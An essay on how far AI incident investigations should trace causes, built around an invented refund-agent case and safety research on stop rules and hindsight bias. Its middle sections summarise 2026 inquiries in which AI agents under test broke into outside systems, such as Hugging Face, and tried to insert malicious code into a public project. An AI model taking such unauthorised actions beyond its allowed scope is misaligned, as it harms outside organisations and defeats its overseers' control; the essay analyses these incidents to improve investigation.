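# Where AI incident investigations should stop tracing causes

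## What an incident investigation counts as a cause

An incident investigation examines how a harmful or nearly harmful event happened, usually to prevent another. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for this work, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. The subject became urgent in the second half of 2026, when two AI companies and a British government body published long inquiries into AI systems that had acted against outside people and computer systems during tests.

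An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm or came close to it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, uses "incident" only for events that led, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, property, rights, communities, the environment or critical infrastructure. It calls events that could plausibly have led to such harm "hazards". Investigators have reason to study both, since a near miss and a harmful event can have the same causes and differ only in luck.

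Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to decide where to stop tracing them.

### The refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop that sells kitchen equipment uses an AI agent to deal with customers in its chat window. The core of the agent is a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Ordinary software around the model lets it act through tools, including one that looks up orders and another that pays refunds. The company that trained the model is the developer. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that put the model to work and chose its tools, permissions and instructions. The user is whoever directs or supervises the system while it runs, in this case the customer using the chat window.

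A customer asks a shop's AI agent for a £600 refund on a coffee machine bought four months earlier. The shop only gives refunds within thirty days of purchase, but the customer falsely claims that a manager agreed to this one last week. The agent pays the £600, and an investigator then tries to find out why.

1. Why did the shop lose £600? The agent used the refund tool on a purchase that was far outside the thirty-day limit.
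2. Why did the agent do that? The customer's message mentioned a manager's approval.
3. Why was a mention enough? The model treated a claim that somebody had approved the refund as though it were the approval.
4. Why could a misreading move £600? The shop had set no cap on the refund tool, and no employee had to confirm a large payment.
5. Why did the model misread the message at all? The developer had trained it mostly on conversations with truthful customers, and had rewarded replies that customers rated highly.
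6. Why did the developer not correct for that? Its budget paid for one round of testing before release, and the team spent the money on dangers that looked worse than wrong refunds.
7. Why was there only one round? No regulation required more, and rival developers were releasing new models every few months.

It is easy to add an eighth question. Perhaps legislators had written no rule because few shops had reported such losses, and few shops had reported them because no rule required it. Each answer names an event or condition that has causes of its own, so nothing in the list marks one of them as the last.

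The investigator also made a choice that the list doesn't show. Instead of following from answer 4, question 5 goes back to the misreading and turns to the developer. The investigator could have stayed with the shop and asked why it had set no cap, and might have learned that two engineers had built the agent in a hurry before Christmas, or that the refund tool came without a cap and nobody changed the setting. An incident has many lines of causes leading back from it, which we can call branches. A series of "whys" follows one branch at a time and does not record the others it skips.

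Causes further back in the chain also affect more cases. The customer's message affects this refund and hardly any other, while the developer's training affects every shop that uses the model, and the missing regulation affects thousands of agents that have never paid a wrong refund. Fixing an earlier cause could therefore prevent more incidents, but earlier causes explain less about why this shop lost this money on this evening.

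Ezell and colleagues sort such causes into three categories. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, decides or acts, such as the model's misreading. Contextual factors are conditions of the particular task, such as the user's message and the available tools, and include problems such as excessive tool access. System factors are development and design choices that stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, but in this scheme they arise from contextual and system factors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws in outputs and behaviour, without claiming that the model has a mind, and "misread" has the same sense in the refund case.

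Their example of a customer-support agent shows why an investigator should look beyond the visible error. The agent normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice, but sometimes a limit on requests blocks the lookup and the agent gives generic advice instead. Anyone who saw only the replies would suspect the model, even though the condition that changed was in the tool.

Ezell and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the categories are unclear. A reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour in training, is part of the system but also expresses the task. They advise putting a doubtful factor in whichever category best helps investigators find a remedy. This is sensible, but it means that the wish to fix something already influences what investigators record as a cause. The three categories also have no obvious place for the developer's budget or missing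 regulation. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an older aviation scheme that they describe, does cover the organisation's practices. Each scheme therefore includes an assumption, made before any investigation begins, about how far back to look.

### The counterfactual test and the root cause

Investigators usually identify causes with the counterfactual test, in which they consider whether the incident would still have happened if one factor had been different. With a £100 cap on the refund tool, the shop could not have lost £600. Without the sentence about the manager, the agent would probably have quoted the thirty-day rule. The missing cap and the sentence both pass the test, and each is a contributing factor, meaning a condition or action that made the incident more likely or worse. The missing cap may only have made the incident worse, because a cap might still have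 let a £100 mistake through.

For AI models, the test often has to compare how frequently the outcome occurs with and without the suspected cause. A model can respond differently to the same message on different occasions, so one rerun of the conversation proves little. Suppose the shop reruns the conversation a hundred times as the customer wrote it, and the agent pays the refund in forty. In a hundred reruns without the sentence about the manager, it pays in two. The sentence made the refund twenty times as likely, although it neither guaranteed the refund nor was strictly necessary for it.

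The test has two practical weaknesses. It counts too many things as causes. If the shop had never sold coffee machines, nobody would have asked for a refund on one, but no sensible investigator would list selling them as a cause. The test can also miss causes. Suppose the customer had attached a screenshot of a supposed approval, and either the screenshot or the sentence would have been enough to trigger the payment. Removing only one of them would not have stopped the payment, so the test counts neither as a cause. The investigator has to remove both together to see that they mattered.

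Claims about what would have prevented an incident also become vaguer and harder to test as investigators trace causes further back. "Had there been a £100 cap" describes a definite change that the shop can try out in an afternoon. "Had the training been different" is indefinite until somebody specifies the difference, and testing it may mean training a model again. "Had there been a regulation" is vaguer still, because it leaves open whether the regulation would have covered refunds, whether the developer would have obeyed it, and whether the tests it required would have caught this error. The evidence usually runs out well before the chain of causes does. That is a practical reason to stop, but investigators can easily mistake it for the end of the chain.

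Many people still hope to find a root cause, the cause at which an investigation stops and which it treats as basic. Whether any incident has one is disputed. In the refund case, nearly every answer in the list could be called the root cause, and the response would depend on which one the investigator chose, even though the facts are the same. If the investigator stops at the customer's message, the root cause is a false claim and the shop closes the customer's account. If the investigator stops at the refund tool, the shop sets a cap on refunds. If the investigator stops at the training, the developer has work to do and the shop may do nothing.

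The term "root cause" is useful because it encourages investigators to look past the nearest error to flaws in development, which, as Ezell and colleagues note, can be responsible for a whole class of incidents. But the singular is misleading when several causes act together. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the problem came from a combination of training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. If that is right, an investigator who insisted on a single root cause would have had to pick one of the changes more or less arbitrarily.

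The term is nevertheless in official and everyday use. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but Ezell and colleagues complained at the time that the EU had not described how to conduct one. After the 2026 incidents, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked for in-depth investigations of the worst cases, led or reviewed by outside researchers. The Decoder reported the proposal in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

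A stop rule is the criterion by which an investigator ends the search for causes. Investigators may state their rule at the outset or never notice they have one. The shop's rule might be "stop at the first thing we can change ourselves" or, less defensibly, "stop at the first thing that is somebody else's fault".

### Three incidents from 2026

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI investigated with advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on a separate inquiry, mostly covering 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging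 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

In four incidents, Claude models made by Anthropic gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to be simulations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic found three of the incidents in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The fourth, from January 2026, came to light in August. On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment that revised its first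 diagnosis, and announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

**The AISI incident.** Between 25 and 28 July 2026, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI found such actions in 10 of 122 runs, nine with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of resulting harm. It published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. Two further inquiries, published on 23 October, examined alignment, which AISI (2026) explains as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. They were AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment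 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI is also sharing its transcripts, the step-by-step records of the runs, with METR for an independent review.

The refund case has a separate party for each role, but these tests do not. In a test, the deployer is the evaluator, the organisation that sets the task and runs the model, so OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the Hugging Face incident. However, the tasks it used came from ExploitGym, a benchmark with its own developers, and METR found that some of them were impossible, which those developers had not intended. Anthropic was likewise both developer and deployer of the Claude models, but an outside company, Irregular, had built the environments in which they ran. AISI was only a deployer, and two developers had supplied the models that misbehaved.

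The user is harder to identify because, in Anthropic's incidents, no person took part in the exchange once a run had started. The closest equivalent was the staff who could watch.

Separating the roles is still useful when one company fills several. Training a model and connecting it to a network are different jobs, often with different people in charge, and neither group can learn from "OpenAI caused it" what to change. Some factors also involve more than one role. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which can't be assigned wholly to either organisation. AISI could run its models without the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it was a trusted testing partner. That choice traces back to both the evaluator, which wanted the filters off, and the developers, which allowed it.

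Investigators also use the counterfactual test in these inquiries, mostly without naming it. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In July it had also thought it likely that Claude would never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Both statements can be true, in which case the failed isolation and the unclear prompt are both contributing factors, and the test doesn't establish which is more basic. The claim about isolation is stronger, because a model with no route to the internet cannot attack anything there, while the claim about the prompt is a prediction of how a model would have behaved.

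In some of the runs AISI compared, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI also found the unauthorised behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt cannot explain every case, and the search for causes should not end there. The fault may still have made the behaviour more frequent, but ten runs not set up as an experiment are too few to show by how much.

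### Cause, blame and liability

A cause is something that made a difference. A person is to blame if they acted worse than they should have, given what they knew and what they could do. Legal liability concerns who the law requires to pay or face a penalty. People often confuse the three, and investigators who do so tend to treat blameworthy conduct as a cause even when it made no difference.

In the refund case, causation, blame and liability can fall on different parties. Suppose the customer lied about the manager, or instead misunderstood somebody on the telephone and honestly believed that the refund was agreed. The customer's messages and the agent's actions are the same in both versions, so the counterfactual test gives the same result, but only the liar deserves blame. The engineer who left the refund tool uncapped also contributed to the loss. Whether that was careless depends on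 what the engineer knew about the model and whether anyone had allowed time to set a cap. An insurance contract may make an insurer that had no part in the event liable for the whole loss, while the legislators who wrote no rule will pay nothing.

Many engineers keep blame out of the inquiry by holding a "blameless postmortem", a review after a failure in which participants look for the conditions that made an error possible and leave aside who deserves reproach. They reason that people who fear punishment keep quiet about what they did, depriving the inquiry of its best witnesses. Anthropic invoked this tradition in July when it wrote that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It was deciding who would do the work rather than making a finding about causes, since it said in the same account that precautions on Irregular's side as well as its own could have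 prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Investigators who never ask who could have acted differently may miss some causes, such as a manager ignoring a warning.

The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the 2026 incidents had raised questions about legal liability. One of them concerns intent. The security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that a hacking offence requires someone to break in knowingly, and that the law on hacking by AI remains unclear. OpenAI may never have intended an attack on Hugging Face, but it clearly helped cause one by building the models and running them with reduced safeguards. A prosecutor looking for someone who acted knowingly might therefore stop tracing causes much earlier than an engineer looking for a safeguard to repair.

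## Setting the stop rule before the search begins

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990) that an investigator's purpose affects where the search for causes ends. Investigators who want to explain an accident stop once the events make sense to them. Those who want to assign responsibility stop at somebody who made an error while in control of their own actions. Those who want to improve the system look for a point at which a change would help, whether or not anyone did anything wrong there.

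Leplat and Rasmussen (1984), in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents*, had already written that how far back to go is a matter of "practical judgement" that depends on the purpose. In one of their examples, a driver's usual lorry has broken down. The replacement is overloaded and has faulty brakes, and roadworks force the driver onto a detour with a steep hill, where the lorry runs into a wall. The brakes, the load and the hill are enough to explain the crash. A court would also want to know who let the lorry leave in that state. An engineer might propose a sign to keep heavy vehicles off the detour, even if nobody was to blame for its absence.

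Leplat and Rasmussen prefer looking for improvements to looking for causes, but they concede that anyone can think of many changes that would have prevented a single accident. They suggest comparing many similar accidents and keeping the changes that would have helped repeatedly. A shop with one wrong refund can't do this, but a developer with reports from hundreds of shops could.

Rasmussen also observed that investigators usually leave their stop rule unstated. Cedergren and Petersen (2011) compared national accident investigation boards in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*. They described how, when investigators choose a stop rule arbitrarily, their assumptions about how accidents happen largely decide which causes they emphasise.

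Investigators do better to choose the stop rule before the search begins, because by the end everybody knows whom each rule would embarrass. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates air, sea and rail accidents without assigning blame. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) warns that parties with money or reputation at stake may concentrate on factors unrelated to their own organisation. If the shop learns that its own engineers left the refund tool uncapped and only then picks a stop rule, it will be tempted to pick one that stops the search at the customer. Choosing earlier doesn't remove the temptation, but it makes a change of rule visible. Since nobody knows at the start how long the chain of causes will be, the rule has to be a test that investigators can apply to each new cause they find.

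### Familiar explanations

Investigators are likely to stop when they reach a familiar kind of event. Rasmussen's example, which The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* (2026) retells for scuba divers, is a house fire attributed to a short circuit. People used to wooden houses with open wiring accept this explanation at once, while people used to brick houses want to know more, because they expect a short circuit to blow a fuse.

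Stopping at a familiar cause saves time and is often right, but a familiar explanation is comforting even when it is wrong. Erik Hollnagel and Fiona Macleod, writing in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), quote Nietzsche to this effect and give the Chernobyl nuclear accident as one of their examples. In 1986 an international advisory group attributed the accident mainly to a familiar cause, the operators' errors and violations, in combination with certain features of the reactor. By 1992 the group gave far more weight to the reactor's physical characteristics and the design of its control rods and safety systems.

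In the refund case, the stopping place would depend on who was investigating. A shopkeeper knows about dishonest customers and would stop at the false claim in answer 2. An AI engineer knows that models can accept claims too readily and would stop at the misreading in answer 3. Neither would have much reason to ask about the missing cap. This rule is particularly risky for AI agents because they are new, so the explanations familiar to investigators come from older problems such as fraud and software bugs.

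### Causes that somebody can fix

For investigators who want to prevent the next incident, a better reason to stop is that they have reached something somebody can change. In the refund case, that is probably the cap, which would also limit losses from errors nobody has thought of yet.

This rule seems to be common. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from fields including rail, nuclear power and healthcare. Many investigations stopped at what the researchers call "preventable causes", the level at which investigators could find a remedy that was practical at the time. According to Ben Hutchinson's summary of the study, investigators might also stop when they had checked off all the facts, when they seemed to have described the whole chain of events, after going three steps up from the event,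 or after finding about five things to fix. A limit of three steps or five fixes may keep an investigation within its budget, but it isn't based on anything about the incident.

The investigators' own accounts suggested that they often settled on remedies first and then found causes to match, although they believed they worked in the opposite order. An investigation might support a change that the organisation was already considering, and managers did not always welcome criticism of themselves. A follow-up report, *Olycksutredning och sedan* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012), concluded that the choice of remedies depended only partly on which causes the analysis had found most important. It also depended on how easily investigators could think of a concrete proposal.

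Twenty-two interviews cannot establish how common each rule is, and people don't always describe their own habits accurately. However, these investigators had little reason to exaggerate how far they fell short of an ideal they believed in. Lundberg and colleagues accept that it may be sensible to choose from the feasible fixes, but they object to treating the result as a full picture of what causes accidents.

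The easiest fix can also be a weak one. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) examined 302 root cause analyses that a large American hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. The hospital's teams proposed remedies in only 106 of them, for a total of 499 remedies. Training accounted for 20% of these, changes to a process for 19.6% and reminders of an existing policy for 15.2%. Changes to the physical environment, to computer systems and to the institution together made up about 11%. Safety engineers would generally like to see more of these three kinds of change, because they prefer to design a hazard out of a system. They rank warnings to staff last, because people keep making mistakes however often they are reminded not to.

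In one of the hospital's cases, surgical staff left a sponge inside a patient. The investigating team judged the hospital's sponge-counting policy "effective as written", named human error as a factor, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. It could have gone on to ask why a good policy had not produced a correct count.

The hospital's procedure may have encouraged teams to stop early. Each team had to choose one of four verdicts on whether the hospital had met the standard of care. When the verdict was that the hospital had met the standard and no action was needed, the team proposed no remedies. But patients can be harmed even when everyone meets the standard, and some of those cases may have had causes worth fixing.

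Sponges and other objects left inside patients led to 25 of the 302 analyses, and the cases kept recurring throughout the eight years. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that weak remedies were responsible, which is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so there was roughly one such case per 11,000 operations. An event that rare would recur from time to time even if the remedies had halved its frequency. The study also covers only one hospital and did not track whether individual remedies worked.

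What an investigation finds depends heavily on whether investigators stop at the first cause they can fix or continue as long as they keep finding more. A shop that caps its agent's refunds and ends the investigation there won't learn that the agent also believes customers without checking when no refund is involved, such as when someone asks it to send an existing order to a new address.

### The edge of the organisation's control

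The shop can read its own records, interview its own staff and change its own settings, but it can do none of this at the developer. It would naturally trace each branch only as far as its control extends. It could then follow its own branch well past the missing cap, to the engineers who built the agent in a hurry and the manager who wanted it ready for Christmas, but it would stop at the misreading on the branch through the model.

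Each organisation then investigates its own part and can miss causes that lie between organisations. Suppose the developer's manual recommends a cap on payments, but only in a chapter addressed to banks. The shop's investigators find that their engineers followed the chapter for shops, and the developer's investigators find that the manual covers payment caps. Both findings are correct, but neither organisation discovers that the advice never reached the shop's engineers. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access was a real example of a cause that two organisations shared.

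Incident reports can omit outside pressure in the same way. The Human Diver describes a construction company whose client often pressed it to deliver, which led to errors and accidents. The client never appeared in the company's incident reports.

Investigators can look for these gaps deliberately. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson developed a method in which incident investigators at a Swedish air traffic organisation held workshops to find blind spots in their own practice. The blind spots listed in HindSight, an aviation safety magazine, include the division of air traffic services among several organisations, recommendations that would make working relationships uncomfortable, and the stop rule itself.

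### A person who could have decided otherwise

Courts and disciplinary panels need to find a person or body that could have decided otherwise. Investigators with no interest in blame also have some reason to look for one, because people can decide differently next time. But many searches may end at a person only because it is difficult to continue tracing causes "through" a human being, an explanation that Rasmussen suggested and the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson takes up in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Investigators can examine a valve that opened by itself, but if an operator opened it, they have to rely on the operator's memory and honesty.

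In one of Leveson's cases, American forces mistakenly shot down a US Army helicopter over Iraq's no-fly zone in 1994. According to the official report, the helicopter's pilots had failed to switch to the required radio frequency, which made them look partly at fault. An independent account added that the American commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from the requirement in order to deal with a different safety problem, so the pilots had been following orders. The official chain of events stopped one step too early to include the exemption.

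This rule ends the search for the refund's cause at the customer if the customer lied about the manager's approval. But if the customer honestly misunderstood a telephone call, the investigator has to look elsewhere and finds too many candidates. The engineer could have set a cap, the shop's manager could have delayed the launch, someone at the developer could have paid for more testing, and legislators could have required that testing. To choose among them, the investigator has to judge what each should have known and done. The rule doesn't cover that, so it suits an inquiry into liability better than an attempt to learn from the incident.

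The agent fits the rule badly. It could have refused the refund, but disciplining it would be pointless. But investigators can run the same conversation a hundred times, which they could never do with a human shop assistant, so they have less excuse for stopping at the agent than at a person.

### Where the evidence runs out

Sometimes investigators stop because they run out of evidence, which is honest as long as they say so. In May 2005 a Fairchild Metro 23 aircraft crashed near Lockhart River in Queensland. The ATSB acknowledges that many experts may have thought it likely that poor teamwork between the pilots contributed. But the investigators had no cockpit voice recording, so they made no such finding. The ATSB does not accept opinions about what usually happens in such accidents as sufficient evidence of what happened in a particular one.

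Investigators are especially likely to assume that the causes end where the evidence does when some branches leave more evidence than others. Software can log every message and tool use, but people seldom take minutes of a hurried conversation about a launch date. In the refund case, the shop would have complete records of the chat and the refund tool's settings, so it could establish answers 1 to 4 fairly well. Answer 5 depends on records that only the developer has and may not want to share. If the shop writes only that "the model misread the message", a reader may think that the misreading had no further cause. It would be more accurate to add that the shop could not find out why the model misread it.

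### How far back is too far

Investigators may also stop because a factor seems too remote to matter, and simple arithmetic gives some support for this. In an ATSB example, a shift roster may have made a first mate tired, and the tiredness may have led to the mate's mistake. If each link has a likelihood of 67%, the likelihood that the roster contributed to the mistake could be as low as 45% (0.67 × 0.67). This assumes that the links are independent and that the roster could have contributed only by causing tiredness. On the same assumptions, a chain of five such links would have a likelihood of about 14%.

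The result depends heavily on how strong the links are. If each link were 90% likely, the chain of two would be 81% likely and the chain of five 59%. A distant cause with strong links can therefore be a safer finding than a near one with a weak link. In the refund case, an investigator using this rule would probably stop at the training or the testing budget, because it is so unclear what a regulation would have changed.

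James Reason, a British psychologist, did much to turn investigators' attention from pilots and operators to their organisations, and the ATSB based its framework on his work. But in 1997 he wrote that the search for the origins of accidents was growing ever wider, moving from the organisation to regulators and in some cases to the economy and society. He suspected that the pendulum "may have swung too far".

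Reason argued that remote factors explain little because they are present everywhere. Nearly every company has a limited budget and works under imperfect regulation, including companies that had no accident. The missing regulation in the refund case is one such factor. Reason was also concerned that the managers who have to act on an investigation's findings cannot change these factors.

This argument is strong for explanation but weaker for prevention. A condition that is the same everywhere may still raise the number of incidents everywhere. If no country requires developers to test for wrong refunds, comparing developers can't show the effect of such a requirement, even if introducing one would halve the losses. Reason seems to have accepted something like this. In a 2006 reply to critics, Reason and colleagues wrote that the long connections between an organisation and an accident may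 be hard to control but can still offer "a real opportunity for effective accident prevention".

Leveson objects to stopping early. She argues that the choice of a first event is arbitrary, that the foundations of an accident often go back years, and that if one event had not triggered it, another would have. In one of her examples, the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, in June 1972, and part of the passenger floor collapsed, taking with it the control cables in the floor. The pilot had practised flying with the engines alone and landed safely. Federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and decided only to stop handlers from forcing it shut. In March 1974 the same failure happened on a full DC-10 near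 Paris, and 346 people died.

The case is strong evidence against stopping at the nearest human error. It is not much evidence against Reason, because the design of a door and a floor is not remote from an accident in which the door opens and the floor collapses. The government's investigators had also traced the causes far enough to find the problem, but the manufacturer preferred to stop earlier. To refute Reason, Leveson would need a case in which investigators ignored a factor such as commercial pressure or weak regulation, and acting on it would have prevented a later accident. Her own method of analysis extends to managers and regulators, so she does think investigators should look there.

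An argument over a runway accident in Bangkok came closer to the real disagreement, because Young and three colleagues wanted a better explanation of the accident while the ATSB was mainly looking for ways to prevent others. A Boeing 747 had overrun the runway after its captain decided to abandon the landing and then cancelled that decision. In 2005, Young and colleagues complained that the ATSB's report paid too little attention to the cancellation, which they considered the most critical event, and that the organisational factors in the report had no influence on it. The ATSB replied that it had examined the cancellation in detail but had no evidence of what led to it. It devoted much of the report to four other actions by the crew because it could trace those to conditions that might contribute to future accidents.

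### The Australian tests

The ATSB has an explicit stop rule that lets investigators include remote causes without having to pursue them indefinitely. Each suspected factor has to pass certain tests before the rule applies.

Investigators use the test of existence to establish whether the event or condition was really there. The test of influence is a version of the counterfactual test. A factor passes if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been avoided or less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have arisen. "Probably" means a likelihood of more than 66%. A factor that existed and had influence counts as a contributing factor. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* still uses this definition. If a factor existed but fails the test of influence, investigators apply a test of importance to decide whether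 it still belongs in the report.

The missing cap and the customer's sentence about the manager both pass the test of influence. Suppose the shop also discovers that the agent can change a delivery address without any check. This gap did not influence the refund, but it could easily lead to a theft next week, so it passes the test of importance.

Remote factors can pass the test of influence because the ATSB judges each factor against the next one in the chain. If the training had already passed the test, an investigator would need to show only that a bigger testing budget would probably have led the developer to correct the training, not that it would probably have prevented the £600 loss. But because each link is only probable, a factor's connection to the accident becomes less certain with each link. For a factor several links away, the ATSB says only that the accident "may" not have occurred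 without it. The ATSB accepts this because it wants to find problems that could contribute to other accidents, including different kinds of accidents.

Practicability then determines how far the search goes. The ATSB tells its investigators to continue, budget permitting, while they still find significant problems that some organisation could practicably address, and to finish when they reach factors that no organisation could reasonably be expected to address. To judge this, they consider how serious the risk is, what people know about it, what remedies are available and what those would cost. A small railway company, for example, may be unable to afford automatic train protection. Exceptions apply when a risk is too great to tolerate or when an organisation could remove the obstacle to a remedy.

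Investigators can also describe a factor as background without making a finding about it. If an airline trained its pilots badly because the whole industry was short of instructors, the ATSB considers the shortage worth mentioning. It helps explain the airline's conduct and may discourage journalists from putting all the blame on the airline. An investigator could treat the missing regulation in the refund case the same way, and might go further and make a finding about it if a regulator could practicably introduce one.

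The Civil Aviation Safety Authority, Australia's aviation regulator, objected to this framework after the Lockhart River investigation. It argued that the ATSB's model was biased towards blaming organisations such as itself, and that a 66% standard of proof might be too low. According to AeroSafety World (2008), the head of a government review and a state coroner independently found most of the criticism unwarranted, but the coroner doubted that anyone could measure the causes of human behaviour so precisely. The ATSB answered that the figure was only a guide to the meaning of "probable". It added that most of its investigations find no problems at the higher levels of an organisation, either because there is too little evidence or because nobody could practicably have dealt with them.

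Practicability is the weakest part of the rule for anyone who wants to adopt it. The ATSB is independent of the airlines and railways it investigates, so it can decide that a change was practicable even if the company would rather not pay for it. An AI developer investigating its own model would have to decide whether it was practicable to delay the release for another round of tests. Outsiders could challenge that judgement only if the developer stated where it had stopped and why, as The Human Diver advises people to do when they write up diving accidents.

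## Reconstructing events without hindsight

Investigators already know the outcome when they apply a stop rule, and this affects where they want to stop. Suppose that a week before the £600 refund, a shop employee skimmed the agent's log and saw a £12 refund for a whisk bought five weeks earlier. It was one odd line among thousands, and the employee thought little of it and moved on. After the £600 loss, the line looks like a warning and moving on looks like a bad decision. The investigator has also found a person who could have prevented the loss, which makes it tempting to stop tracing causes there.

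Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable once we know it, so the investigator overestimates how easily the employee could have seen the loss coming. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. An investigator with outcome bias would criticise the employee for ignoring the risk, but would have accepted the same behaviour if no loss had followed.

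### How far an outcome changes people's judgement

For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one outcome as the true one, a different outcome for each group, so three groups received a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

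On average, English-speaking students who had read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. In every comparison, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a scale from one to seven, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on average, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. In the same way, an investigator who knows about the £600 refund will pick the whisk out of a log with thousands of other lines.

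People can learn something from how an event ended, so a higher estimate isn't necessarily a mistake. A shop that has lost £600 to a false claim has good reason to think such losses are more likely than it did before. Fischhoff's other two experiments are therefore more worrying. In one, 80 students read an ending but had to answer as they would have without it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had never read an ending. In the other, students had to guess the answers of people who did not know what had happened, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Investigators face much the same task when they try to work out what a responder could have foreseen.

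FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, when they repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues, who reported one of the failures in 2025, concluded that the original finding might not replicate well. Fischhoff's exact figures therefore deserve less confidence than the general tendency.

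*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), a study of outcome bias, comes closer to real investigations because its participants were professionals reviewing work in their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney took 21 cases in which a patient had suffered an injury connected with an anaesthetic. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and divided the versions at random between two sets. Without knowing the purpose of the study, 112 practising anaesthetists judged whether the care had been appropriate.

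In 15 of the 21 pairs, the anaesthetists judged the care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The anaesthetists were using their personal sense of reasonable practice, so a written standard might have made their ratings more consistent. The study also suggests that poor decisions may escape criticism when nothing very bad follows, and an investigator who looks only at disasters will miss those decisions.

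Telling people to avoid hindsight doesn't seem to help much. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for extra precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who decided before any flood thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened judged the city negligent for not taking the precautions, and a procedure meant to reduce hindsight bias made no significant difference.

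Making people argue for other outcomes has worked better. In a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias about a diagnosis if they first had to write down a reason each possible diagnosis might be correct. The shop's investigator could do the same with the £12 refund by listing the innocent explanations that were plausible at the time, such as that the whisk was faulty or that a manager really had approved the refund.

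### Asking why an action made sense

*Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002), by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, describes how these biases enter accident reports. Investigators may collect scattered fragments of evidence and join them into a single theme. For example, after an airliner hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the official report explained the crew's errors partly by their hurry to land. Dekker objects that the remarks used as evidence were spread over more than half an hour of flying, and that each had its own context, which may have been unrelated to the others.

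Investigators also list what people could have done differently. Dekker accepts that this counterfactual test can help to find remedies, but it doesn't explain why people acted as they did. For example, the shop might well have discovered the agent's weakness in time if the employee had reported the whisk, but that doesn't explain why the employee said nothing.

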